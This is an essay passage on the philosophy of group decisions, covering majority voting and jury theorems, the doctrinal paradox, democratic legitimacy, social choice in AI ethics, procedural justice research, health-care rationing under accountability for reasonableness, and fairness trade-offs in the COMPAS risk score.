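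The rule most likely to give the right answer may not give everyone an equal vote. If three committee members judge independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time, majority voting will be right 79.2% of the time. The committee would do better to follow the expert. When we know how reliable each voter is, the best rule gives a voter who is right with probability p a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). In this example, the expert's weight is more than twice the others' combined. Unequal weights violate anonymity, so someone who defends majority voting on grounds of both fairness and accuracy may have to choose between them.

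The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. It is plausible when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty, but less so when a town decides whether to spend its money on a library or a swimming pool.

### The doctrinal paradox

Judges usually have to settle several questions before reaching a verdict. Suppose three judges hear a case in which the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

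| Judge | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | No | Yes | No |
| Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on each issue separately, it finds by 2 to 1 that there was a contract and by 2 to 1 that the defendant breached it, so it holds the defendant liable. If it votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by 2 to 1. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox in *The Many as One*. Each judge has applied the law correctly to their own findings, but the majority's answers on contract, breach and liability together contradict the law.

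May's theorem doesn't help us choose between the two methods, because both use majority voting. It covers how to decide between two answers to a question, but not which question to put to a vote.

We can use Condorcet's assumptions to compare the accuracy of the two methods. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each issue, independently of the other judges and of the other issue. The table gives the court's chance of reaching the correct verdict.

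| What really happened | Voting on each issue | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach, so liable | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two, so not liable | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither, so not liable | 95.3% | 97.7% |

When the defendant really is liable, voting on the verdict does worse than a coin toss, because a judge has to be right about both issues to reach the correct verdict, and the chance of that is 49%. When the defendant isn't liable, voting on the verdict does better. This fits results that Kornhauser and Sager report from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Neither method is always more accurate, but voting on the verdict avoids more false findings of liability, and voting on the issues avoids more false findings of no liability. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse.

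### Demanding reasons from a group

Accuracy may not be all that matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to the reasons for the decision and let them contest those reasons. In the contract case, he would follow the majority's view of the issues. Kornhauser and Sager argue that this should not be a general rule, because groups make several kinds of decision.

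For some decisions, only people's preferences matter. Suppose Patricia, Lisa and Jane are choosing a restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro because she thinks its food is better, and Lisa prefers the rib restaurant for the same reason. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but prefers the bistro because it is just around the corner. If they vote on reasons, they will decide that quality matters more than convenience and that the ribs are better, so they will go to the rib restaurant even though two of the three prefer the bistro. It would be strange to stop Jane from voting for convenience just because her friends care more about quality.

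Voting on reasons makes more sense when there is a fact to discover, but it can still go badly wrong. Suppose a panel of three experts must decide on drastic cuts to car emissions, which all of them agree are justified only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. The first expert accepts both claims. The second accepts the first claim but thinks new technology will prevent the warming. The third expects neither severe warming nor any new technology to prevent it. A majority accepts each claim, so a vote on reasons favors the cuts, even though two of the three experts think they are unjustified.

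But the first expert may not be very sure. If this expert is 70% confident of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%, so the expert should vote against the cuts. All three experts would then vote against the cuts, but a vote on the reasons would still approve them.

It can also be unclear what counts as a reason. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. One-third of a community opposes it, one-third supports it because of gender equality, and one-third because of personal autonomy. Two-thirds reject each argument, but two-thirds think the existing law is unjust. Many supporters may be surer that the law is unjust than of the principle they would use to defend that view. Kornhauser and Sager therefore treat the shared conviction that the law is unjust as the community's reason for changing it.

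They add that a group can't make its reasons consistent by considering one decision at a time. Suppose that law L is justified only if A is true and B is false, law M only if both are false, and law N only if both are true. A legislature that passed all three after voting on the reasons would have affirmed and denied both A and B. It could hardly tell someone who objected to M that it was committed to the reasons for M. To meet Pettit's demand, the legislature would have to keep its reasons consistent across all of its laws, and perhaps with those of earlier legislatures. A court can at least vote issue by issue, because legal doctrine usually identifies the issues. In a legislature, the wording of a bill and the order of amendments determine what comes to a vote.

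These are good objections to a universal rule, but they don't show that a group can ignore its reasons whenever it likes. If the court votes directly on the verdict, the plaintiff loses even though most of the judges think there was a contract and most think there was a breach. The plaintiff can fairly ask which part of the claim failed, and the court as a whole can't say.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges take a "metavote" on which method to use, so that the method suits the case. The judges would first discuss questions such as whether the verdict or its rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. But judges Y and Z both think the defendant should win, and they know which method will produce that result. If they choose it for that reason, the metavote will simply repeat the vote on the verdict.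 The metavote improves the process only if the judges can set aside the result they want.

### Why a democratic decision binds people who lost

Someone who is outvoted may still think the majority is wrong, and showing that the rule satisfies May's conditions may not give that person a reason to obey. Philosophers have explained the legitimacy of democratic decisions in terms of fairness, accuracy or both.

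In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that democratic decisions have authority because everyone has an equal say in them. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone is likely to make mistakes and to favor their own interests. If a few people imposed their view, they would be treating their judgment as worth more than everyone else's. Giving each person an equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as an equal. Someone who ignores a law because they voted against it is therefore claiming a larger say than others have. The same argument limits the majority, which can't appeal to equality to justify taking the vote away from a minority.

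David Estlund objects that fairness alone doesn't explain why we should vote. A town deciding whether to build a library or a swimming pool could toss a coin, which would treat everyone equally and be much cheaper than an election. If we think voting is better, we must want something more than fairness.

A defender of equal say can reply that people's opinions don't affect a coin flip. It satisfies anonymity and neutrality, but not positive responsiveness, because the pool has the same chance whether it has ten supporters or ten thousand. People want equal influence, and with a coin flip nobody has any. But the town could have everyone vote and then draw one ballot from a hat. Each vote would have the same effect on the odds, and a permanent minority of 40% would get its way 40% of the time instead of never. People who still prefer majority voting may do so because it satisfies more people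 or because they think it leads to better decisions. Both reasons depend on results, although Christiano could answer that a random ballot gives one person the final say.

Estlund himself argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a democratic decision binds people partly because democratic procedures tend to get things right more often than chance. A law can therefore bind those who voted against it, even if they were right to do so. Similarly, a jury's verdict can bind a jailer who thinks the defendant is innocent, because it came from a trial that is generally good at finding the truth.

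An obvious objection is that experts might do even better, as in the committee with one member who is right 90% of the time. Estlund replies that being right doesn't give someone the authority to rule. He requires that the case for a procedure be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, which is a form of public justification, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. It is also hard to show that democracy beats chance when people disagree about which decisions were correct. For this, Estlund relies on disasters that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as famine and genocide, rather than on the jury theorem. Voters can share this standard, but it is little help in the case of the library and the pool.

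In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), Fabienne Peter agrees with Estlund that a legitimate procedure has to do more than count votes fairly, because people should also be able to learn from one another. But she thinks legitimacy depends on whether people deliberate as equals and can challenge one another's claims, not on a correct answer that exists independently of the procedure. By this standard, a town that votes after an open debate makes a more legitimate decision than one where only the mayor's friends speak, even if both give everyone one vote and both choose the library.

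Peter's account explains why the debate matters when nobody can say which choice was right, and it covers the part of the process that May's theorem leaves out. But it is harder to explain why exposing claims to criticism is a good way to learn without saying that it tends to remove errors. Peter can reply that openness to criticism is part of what makes a belief justified, whether or not it makes the belief more likely to be true. People who value deliberation mainly because it prevents bad decisions will find Estlund's explanation more natural.

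### Following society's views by machine

The same arguments from fairness and accuracy appear in proposals to build AI systems that follow society's combined ethical views instead of principles chosen by their designers. Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observes that the two arguments conflict. To say that a crowd gives better answers, we need a standard of what is better that doesn't come from the crowd, but the point of consulting everyone equally was to avoid such a standard. Baum also thinks some designers like these proposals because they would rather not deal with ethical questions themselves.

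Baum argues that designers can't avoid deciding whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, because society has no single combined view for a machine to find. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast and pollute more, because the people who breathe the fumes have no say. Children and future generations raise the same problem on a larger scale.

Even after the designers have decided whose views count, different ways of measuring those views can give different answers. An environmentalist who drives fast will appear to value speed if the car watches her drive, and fuel efficiency if it asks her how she ought to drive. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found annual rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm of 100 in ten years counts as about 186 today, while at an infinite rate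 it counts as nothing.

Combining the views is also difficult. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a few persistent users taught it to be obscene. One vote per individual would have prevented that, but if AI systems had votes too, someone could add millions of votes by copying one system.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because its answers will depend on how they set it up. They could let people vote on who gets to vote, but someone has to choose the first voters. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and other countries, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

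These problems also affect parliaments and elections, as Baum acknowledges, so they don't show that consulting people is pointless. A designer who surveys a million people and chooses how to count their answers still imposes less on people than one who asks nobody. Baum accepts this but thinks deciding who counts may matter more than deciding whether to consult people. A machine that follows public opinion and one that maximises welfare may behave alike if both give weight to future generations, and very differently if only one does.

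In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) focus on how a system combines different considerations. (Seth Baum wrote the earlier paper.) They call the choice of an aggregation method "a normative decision in its own right". In their example, a social media platform has to decide whether to remove the well-known photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack.

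| Option | Protecting children | Public access | Preserving history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | Favorable | Neutral | Unfavorable |
| Keep it | Unfavorable | Favorable | Favorable |

If the system counts favorable marks, keeping the photograph wins 2 to 1. If it judges each option by its most important consideration, the options tie when that consideration is history for removal and child protection for keeping, because both marks are unfavorable. If it permits only options with at least two favorable marks, it must keep the photograph. If it forbids any option with an unfavorable mark, it forbids both. The marks are the same in every case, so the different results come from the method of combining them.

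Baum and Slavkovik argue that using public opinion moves this moral choice elsewhere, often where it is harder to see. For example, the platform could ask people whether to keep the photograph, or it could ask them about each consideration and apply a rule to their answers. As in the contract case, the two methods could give opposite results, and someone at the platform would have to choose between them.

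## Justifying a decision to the people it affects

Whoever decides how the platform counts people's opinions will have to defend that decision to users who wanted the opposite result. Users may accept the decision without good reason, as Moreau's patients accept guesswork they don't know about. They may also reject it despite good reason to accept it, as a losing party in court may reject a verdict that a careful judge explained well.

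Psychologists who study fair procedures mostly investigate what people accept. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), for example, write in *An integrative framework* that they study people's perceptions of justice, not any objective definition of it. Philosophers and health policy researchers have instead tried to work out when people have reason to accept a decision that goes against them.

### Control over the process

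The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker did much of the early research. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) describes laboratory experiments on adversary trials, in which each side presents its own case, and inquisitorial trials, in which the court takes charge of the investigation. Diamond and Zeisel explain in a review of the book that these two systems divide the English-speaking countries from continental Europe.

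According to *What is procedural justice?*, Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, which is control over the opportunity to present evidence in a dispute, from decision control, which is control over the final decision. Two neighbours who take a quarrel about a fence to a judge give up decision control, but they keep process control if each can call witnesses.

*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers led 111 male students to believe that they faced a charge of wrongdoing, although the students knew they were innocent. After an adversary or a nonadversary trial, the researchers told each student that he had been found innocent or guilty. The students thought that the adversary procedure was fairer and that its verdicts were fairer, more accurate and less biased. They could tell that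 a guilty verdict was wrong under either procedure, so their opinion of the procedure seems to have affected their opinion of the verdict.

Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) summarize early findings that people consider a procedure fairer if it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when the result is poor. One explanation is that speaking may get them a better result. Another is that they value being heard in itself, perhaps as a sign of respect.

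In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that separated these explanations. Students had to draw up class schedules, and an experimenter set a target for how many they should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others could do so only after the experimenter had announced it and said it would not change. The rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

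Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps because they could hope to influence the target. Those who spoke afterwards could not influence it, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

People may not need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was, but using it did not. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that decision makers also seem fairer when they justify their decisions, and that this effect is independent of whether they let people speak.

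### A hearing that changes nothing

An organisation can therefore make people feel fairly treated without giving them any influence over the decision. Suppose an insurer's panel decides on Monday not to pay for a patient's drug. On Wednesday the panel invites her in, listens for half an hour and politely explains the refusal. She will probably feel better treated than if she had only received a letter. But the panel would have refused whatever she said, even if she had shown that it had confused her with another patient.

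We can't tell this from one refusal, because an open-minded panel might also have heard her and refused. As with a committee's voting rule, we have to ask what the panel would have done in other cases. If nothing she could have said would have changed the decision, being allowed to speak gave her no more reason to accept it than she had on Monday.

Such hearings can still be worthwhile. A family may want to address the driver who killed their son even though the judge has already chosen a sentence, and nobody deceives them if they know this. In the 1990 experiment, the students who spoke after their target was set also knew that it was final. But people give higher ratings when they speak before a decision, so an insurer would gain most by pretending that its panel had not yet decided.

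Organisations are most tempted to look fair without being fair when the news is bad. *High procedural fairness*, an article about employees, explains that people support a decision more when it favors them, but that the difference is smaller when they think the procedure was fair. An organisation that wants support therefore gains most from looking fair to the people it turns down, who also have the most to lose if the panel wasn't listening. For this reason, MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*.

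### Training police officers to treat people fairly

Students have little at stake in a laboratory. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial with police in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They defined procedural justice as letting people speak, being neutral, treating people with dignity and respect, and showing trustworthy motives.

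Researchers matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly picked one from each pair to receive 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The other officers received only the half-day on policing high-crime places that was also part of the longer course. The researchers then chose 40 high-crime residential blocks in each city and randomly assigned half of them to officers who had taken the longer course. The trial lasted nine months in each city. Observers rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public, without knowing which officers had taken the longer course.

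| What observers scored | Mean, trained officers | Mean, other officers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting people speak | 1.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Neutrality | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Respect | 1.99 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Trustworthy motives | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Overall procedural justice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 0.39 |
| Disrespect | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.51 |

The last column adjusts for differences between cities and for repeated observations of the same officers. Only the difference in trustworthy motives could easily be due to chance. Weisburd and colleagues also report that the training reduced arrests and crime and improved residents' views about police harassment and violence. They asked residents about police fairness and legitimacy too, but do not claim that those views improved.

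Only 14 officers took the longer course. They knew when an observer was in the car and had learned what good behavior looks like, so some of the difference may have come from behaving better while being watched. Being watched would not explain the fall in arrests. The effect on residents may also be larger than the survey could detect, because the trained officers provided only about half to three-fifths of the police time on their blocks.

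*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a systematic review of 28 studies of similar police training. People who dealt with officers in the training groups had 1.75 times the odds of reporting satisfaction and confidence, and 1.62 times the odds of complying and cooperating. The odds ratio for seeing the police as legitimate was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the training had no effect.

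Unlike the insurer's hearing, the training changed what happened to people. Officers were disrespectful less often and made fewer arrests, so residents who thought better of them had some reason to do so. But an officer can be polite during an unlawful search, so a survey of how people felt won't show whether a search was lawful.

### Rationing when people disagree about principles

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what would give patients good reason to accept a refusal of treatment. No health system can pay for everything that might help, and people disagree about how to choose. In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, Daniels describes three unresolved disputes.

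People disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should get. Suppose a health plan can afford only one of two treatments. The patients who need the first are much worse off, but the second would do more good in total. A few people always favor the worst-off, and a few always favor the greatest total benefit. Most would give up some total benefit to help the worst-off, but they disagree about how much.

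People also disagree about when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to one. In 1990 a commission in Oregon published a ranking of treatments that put tooth capping above appendectomy. An appendectomy saves a life but cost about $4,000, far more than a cap. Suppose a cap costs $50 and does one-fiftieth as much good as an appendectomy. For $4,000 the state can buy 80 caps, which together do 80/50 = 1.6 times as much good as one appendectomy, so capping ranks higher.

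People also disagree about whether to aim for the best outcome or to give everyone a fair chance. Suppose Alice and Betty need the same donor heart. Alice would live for 2 years with it and Betty for 20, and without it each will die within a week. Betty would get the heart if only outcomes mattered, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance. The philosopher Dan Brock suggested giving each person a chance in proportion to her benefit. Alice would then have a 2 in 22 chance, or about 9%.

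Cost-effectiveness analysis gives an answer in all three disputes by directing money where it buys the most health. It gives no priority to the sickest, adds up benefits of any size and gives Betty the heart. Daniels objects that this assumes a gain to one person always makes up for a loss to another, which is contested.

Another approach is to ask the public how they would make these trade-offs and use the average answer. Daniels thinks such surveys are useful information but can't replace argument. A group can vote on a flavor of ice cream, but moral convictions are different from tastes. People who think a policy is wrong want to hear the reasons for it, and the fact that most people disagree with them is not a reason to think it right.

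Some countries first set up national commissions to solve the problem by writing down principles. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, cites an argument that these principles proved too general and unclear in practice. He and Sabin proposed that people who can't agree on principles might still agree on a fair process for making decisions.

### One refused drug

Their proposal, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. An insurer's decision about clopidogrel, a blood thinner, shows what they require. When Daniels wrote about the drug in the 1990s, it cost much more than aspirin and was about 8% more effective at preventing heart attacks in high-risk patients. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 such patients on aspirin have a heart attack each year. Clopidogrel would prevent 8 of these. If it costs $800 more per patient, the insurer would spend an extra $800,000 on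 the 1,000 patients, or $100,000 for each heart attack prevented. Suppose the insurer refuses to pay.

| Condition | What it requires | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The decision and the reasons for it are public | The insurer publishes the $100,000 figure and its calculation |
| Relevance | Everyone affected can agree that the reasons bear on how to meet patients' needs with limited money | "This money will help other patients more" qualifies, but "our shareholders want a larger dividend" does not |
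| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it | A patient who can't take aspirin can ask for clopidogrel |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the other conditions | A regulator checks published reasons and the handling of appeals |

Publicity also lets patients compare decisions. If the insurer paid for another drug last year at $150,000 per heart attack prevented, they can ask how this case differs. Daniels likens the resulting record to case law.

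The relevance condition is harder for an insurer to meet than it looks. Daniels points out that insurers who refuse a drug seldom say what they will do with the savings. "This money will help other patients more" is a good reason only if the money goes to other patients. A system with a fixed budget for care has to spend the savings on other patients, but an insurer that can spend them on advertising has to show that it will spend them on patients instead.

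An appeal needs a real hearing because the published reason for a refusal may not apply to every patient. If aspirin makes a patient's stomach bleed, her alternative to clopidogrel may be no drug at all, so the 8% figure doesn't describe what she would gain from clopidogrel. A panel that can't change its decision will never discover this.

Suppose the insurer meets all four conditions and still refuses to pay for another patient, who can take aspirin. He may think preventing a heart attack is worth more than $100,000. Daniels holds that the patient can disagree with the decision but can't complain that it is unreasonable, because it rests on considerations he also thinks are relevant.

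### How committees ration in practice

Daniels (2000) discusses research by Singer and colleagues on two committees, one considering new treatments for cancer and the other for heart disease. Committee members valued transparency, but Singer and colleagues did not report whether the patients affected ever learned the reasons for decisions. Revised decisions took more account of differences between patients. The cancer committee's three lay members were more effective than the heart committee's single lay member. Neither committee had to compare different kinds of benefit to different patients within a fixed budget, which Daniels considers a harder task.

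Appeals have their own difficulties. Gkeredakis, Swan and Nicolini (2014), in *Moral judgements as organizational accomplishments*, observed panels in three English health authorities deciding whether to fund treatments the National Health Service did not normally offer. The panels followed official procedures, put together a coherent story about each patient, and then turned the patient into an abstract case they could debate on its merits, without emotion. This helped them reach decisions they could publicly defend as fair, and it may also help them treat similar patients alike. But these patients were asking for exceptions, and an abstract case may leave out the detail that makes someone exceptional.

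Budgets often get less scrutiny than individual requests. Jiwani (2008), in *Ethically Justified System-Level Decisions in Health Care*, writes that Canadian health regions usually made budget decisions through a hidden process. A region with an extra $5 million might have to choose between emergency equipment, shorter waits for hip replacements and a suicide prevention program. Jiwani argues that the region's leaders have no mandate to impose their own principles, because they were appointed or were hired by appointees. He wants them to involve the public and staff and to publish their reasons.

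These studies support some practical advice, such as having more than one lay member. They don't show that patients accept refusals more readily or that money does more good when the four conditions hold. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar health systems that do and don't meet these conditions.

### Who decides which reasons are relevant

Accountability for reasonableness was supposed to work without agreement on principles, but people may need principles to agree on which reasons are relevant. Suppose the insurer refuses an operation to a woman of 85 because a younger patient would gain more years of life. Some people think this reason is obviously relevant, while others think it is discrimination and should carry no weight. They can't settle this by appealing to the relevance condition, because they disagree about how to apply it.

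If everyone has to accept a reason as relevant, one stubborn person can veto any decision. Daniels avoids this by requiring acceptance only from "fair minded people", who look for grounds of cooperation they can justify to one another. But then someone has to decide who is fair-minded. David Estlund raised a similar problem for Rawls's appeal to "reasonable" citizens, since many groups can call themselves reasonable and exclude the others. Daniels also rules out reasons based on religious faith, and a believer may regard that exclusion as taking sides.

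Daniels can reply that agreeing on what is relevant is much easier than agreeing on how much it matters. His own observations support this. If few people always favor the sickest and few always favor the greatest total benefit, most people must think that both considerations matter. They can then accept either as a reason while disagreeing about how much weight to give it. The reply works well for clopidogrel, where hardly anyone would deny that both cost and heart attacks matter, but less well for age, disability or a patient's responsibility for being ill.

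Agreement about which reasons are relevant may also constrain decisions too little. An insurer that is free to choose how much weight each reason gets can justify almost any decision by citing cost when it refuses one drug and medical need when it approves a worse one. The publicity condition limits this by exposing inconsistencies. But an insurer that always gave very little weight to the sickest patients would be consistent and could meet all four conditions.

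### Looking for counter-arguments

One way around the problem is to judge a justification by how well it stands up to objections, instead of deciding in advance which reasons it may contain. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, propose this for analysts who advise organisations. They start from the point that advice can be technically sound and still fail. Around 1970, New York's fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation to work out where to put fire stations. The project was a technical success, but the controversy it caused, some of it with the trade unions, greatly reduced the effect of its recommendations.

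Meinard and Tsoukiàs hold that advice is legitimate if someone produces a justification for it that meets two conditions. The effectiveness condition requires the justification to convince the people the adviser is dealing with. The truthfulness condition requires whoever produced it to have sought as many counter-arguments as possible, from as wide a range as possible, including from outsiders and marginalized people, and to have defended it against them.

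The effectiveness condition alone would favor the most skilful manipulator. Manipulators tend to stress convenient facts and omit the rest, so a search for objections makes manipulation much harder. The insurer's Wednesday hearing might convince the patient and so satisfy the effectiveness condition, but it violates the truthfulness condition because nobody was looking for reasons to change the decision.

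Meinard and Tsoukiàs think a thorough search also settles who has to be convinced. If the adviser finds the objections and answers them all effectively, the justification will by definition convince everyone, but only because an effective answer is one that convinces people. In practice, a frightened patient or someone who owns shares in the drug company may reject a good answer. Few refusals will be legitimate if either person's doubts can make one illegitimate, and if we discount those doubts, we again need a way to tell whose doubts count.

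They admit to other difficulties. Advisers usually talk to representatives, and convincing a union's leaders may not convince its members. Advisers also rely on software, databases and reports that other people produced, and they can't justify every part of these.

An obvious complaint is that "seek counter-arguments" is too vague, since it leaves unclear whether, for example, five minutes of searching would be enough. Meinard and Tsoukiàs reply that the vagueness would be a serious flaw only if they were aiming for an absolute justification, one that answers every possible objection. Nobody can achieve that, because there are infinitely many objections, including some that nobody has thought of yet. They aim for the best justification available in the circumstances, which a new objection or a better-supported proposal can always overturn.

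This explains why they give no fixed limit, but an adviser still needs a way to decide when to stop. The piano seller could stop when seeking another offer was no longer worthwhile. An adviser can reason similarly, but the adviser has to do the searching while other people suffer from a missed objection, so advisers will tend to stop too soon. The standard is more useful for comparing justifications. An insurer that consulted heart patients, people who can't take aspirin and its own critics has a better justification than one that consulted only its accountants. Five minutes is clearly too short if one phone call to a cardiologist would have revealed the problem with aspirin.

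### The COMPAS risk score

Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply their theory to COMPAS, a program that American judges have used to help estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS answered that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

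Both can be right. Suppose a program rates people from two groups that reoffend at different rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program rates high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of reoffenders whom it rates high-risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
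| Share of other people whom it rates high-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, and the program identifies the same share of reoffenders. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group 1. If r is the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of high-risk people who reoffend and d the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk, then

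share of other people rated high-risk = d × r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v

If r differs between the groups but d and v are the same, the result must also differ, unless the program never wrongly rates anyone high-risk or never identifies a reoffender. Outside those two cases, no adjustment to the program can make all three shares equal.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs therefore think arguments about whether COMPAS is fair are inconclusive, since people can defend it with one definition of fairness and condemn it with another. They object that someone imposed one idea of fairness without discussion or explanation, and ignored relevant criticisms. (They say the program processes data on racial origin. Its questionnaire doesn't ask about race, although other answers may be correlated with it.) To make the use of COMPAS legitimate, officials would have to look for criticisms and then convince judges, defendants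 and others affected, even if this meant changing the program or how judges use it.

This objection applies whichever definition of fairness is right. Officials can also address it by publishing the three shares and explaining why they chose to equalise two of them. But someone still has to choose which two. A man in group 1 who wasn't going to reoffend can hear every argument and still think that equal treatment of innocent people matters most. And even if a clever presentation convinced everyone, we might still ask whether the program was unjust. Meinard and Tsoukiàs could answer that a real search for counter-arguments would have revealed the injustice. But then the search is valuable partly because it helps people discover injustice, so the injustice must exist before anyone discovers it.

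### Whether acceptability is only a community's approval

Some people will doubt that there is anything to discover. The account of norms in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) could support this doubt. It compares the mind to a large language model trained on the products of a culture. In this theory, people fundamentally act by completing a pattern, not by maximising anything. They do what someone like them does in a situation like this one.

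Their definition of a norm depends on sanctions, which include anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from prison to a frown. A behavior is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and it must extend beyond family or friends to strangers. Such norms can be arbitrary, like a taboo on a harmless food.

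Leibo and colleagues treat rational choice as one of these norms. Listing the options, evaluating their consequences and choosing the one with the highest expected value is a script that people learn in certain communities. Journals reject economists who violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and companies penalise managers who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis. Other communities do well without the script. The Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Their bow makers don't understand some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and many explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way.

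If this is right, someone might conclude that an acceptable process is simply one that the community rewards people for following. Leibo and colleagues call their view of rationality descriptive, so they need not accept that conclusion, but they write that what counts as rational is "ultimately controlled through sanctioning".

The conclusion is hard to believe where a process has results that we can check. Suppose every hospital approved of doctors who tossed a coin between treatments A and B and frowned on those who read the trials. Coin-tossing would then be normative by the definition, but it would still save only 75 patients in 100, compared with 90 for reading the trials. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that successful prediction can reinforce a norm, especially in communities such as science that look to the physical world for correction. But then those communities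 approve of a process because it succeeds, which means its success is separate from their approval.

Their argument for the theory doesn't establish the stronger conclusion either. They claim that it explains the same behavior as rational-choice theories with fewer assumptions, because it needs no utility function. But it assumes a mind already trained on a whole culture, and it is debatable whether that is a small assumption. Even if the theory does assume less, it explains how people come to hold a standard, not whether the standard is good. Children learn arithmetic through praise and correction, for example, but a wrong answer would still be wrong if their school praised it.

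Fairness is a harder case, because we can't settle whether a patient deserves an explanation by looking at survival rates. Customs about hearings vary, and a rule about who speaks first may rest only on convention. Daniels reports that a Swedish commission gave the sickest patients more priority than many of his students would. The theory predicts this kind of variation, but the variation also strengthens the objection that what counts as a relevant reason depends on whom you ask.

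But in a country where insurers never explain refusals and everyone disapproves of patients who ask, one patient might still ask. She could argue that the insurer may have made a mistake, that she can't correct it without knowing the reason, and that she is the one who will have the heart attack. If acceptability were only approval, her complaint would be false at first and become true once enough people agreed with it, although neither the refusal nor her argument had changed. It makes more sense to say that people came to agree with her because her argument was good.

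A defender of the approval view could say that she is appealing to other norms her community already has, such as correcting mistakes and not harming people carelessly, and that may well be how she persuades her neighbours. But they then have to decide whether those norms apply to insurers, and they can't find out by checking what people currently approve of, since people approve of the silence.

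## Whether a choice stays justified when new facts emerge

When an insurer publishes its reasons, people can more easily see when those reasons are out of date. Suppose an insurer pays for a drug only if it costs at most $90,000 per heart attack prevented. Clopidogrel costs an extra $800,000 per 1,000 patients and fails this test according to the only trial in the insurer's files, so the insurer refuses to pay. Other trials suggest different figures, so we could judge the refusal by at least four bodies of evidence.

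| Evidence used to judge the refusal | Heart attacks prevented | Cost of preventing one | Was the refusal justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer had | 8 | $100,000 | Yes |
| What it should have gathered | 16 | $50,000 | No |
| What is available now | 5 | $160,000 | Yes |
| All the facts | 10 | $80,000 | No |

The second row includes another published trial, which an employee could have found in an afternoon. The third row adds a larger trial that researchers finished two years after the refusal. The last row is for the drug's real effect, which nobody will ever know exactly.

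The third standard is the only one under which a choice can be justified this year and unjustified next year. The other standards depend on what the insurer had in its files, what it could have found that day and how well the drug works, and none of these changes. We may still change our minds about them. If an old email showed that someone at the insurer had read the second trial, for example, we would be correcting our mistake about what the insurer knew.

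As with the allergy of Lind's patient, the third standard is right for deciding what to do next but not for criticizing the original decision. The insurer's staff were at fault for not searching, whatever the second trial showed. If a search would have found nothing, the refusal would have been right on all the evidence then available, but not looking would still have been careless.

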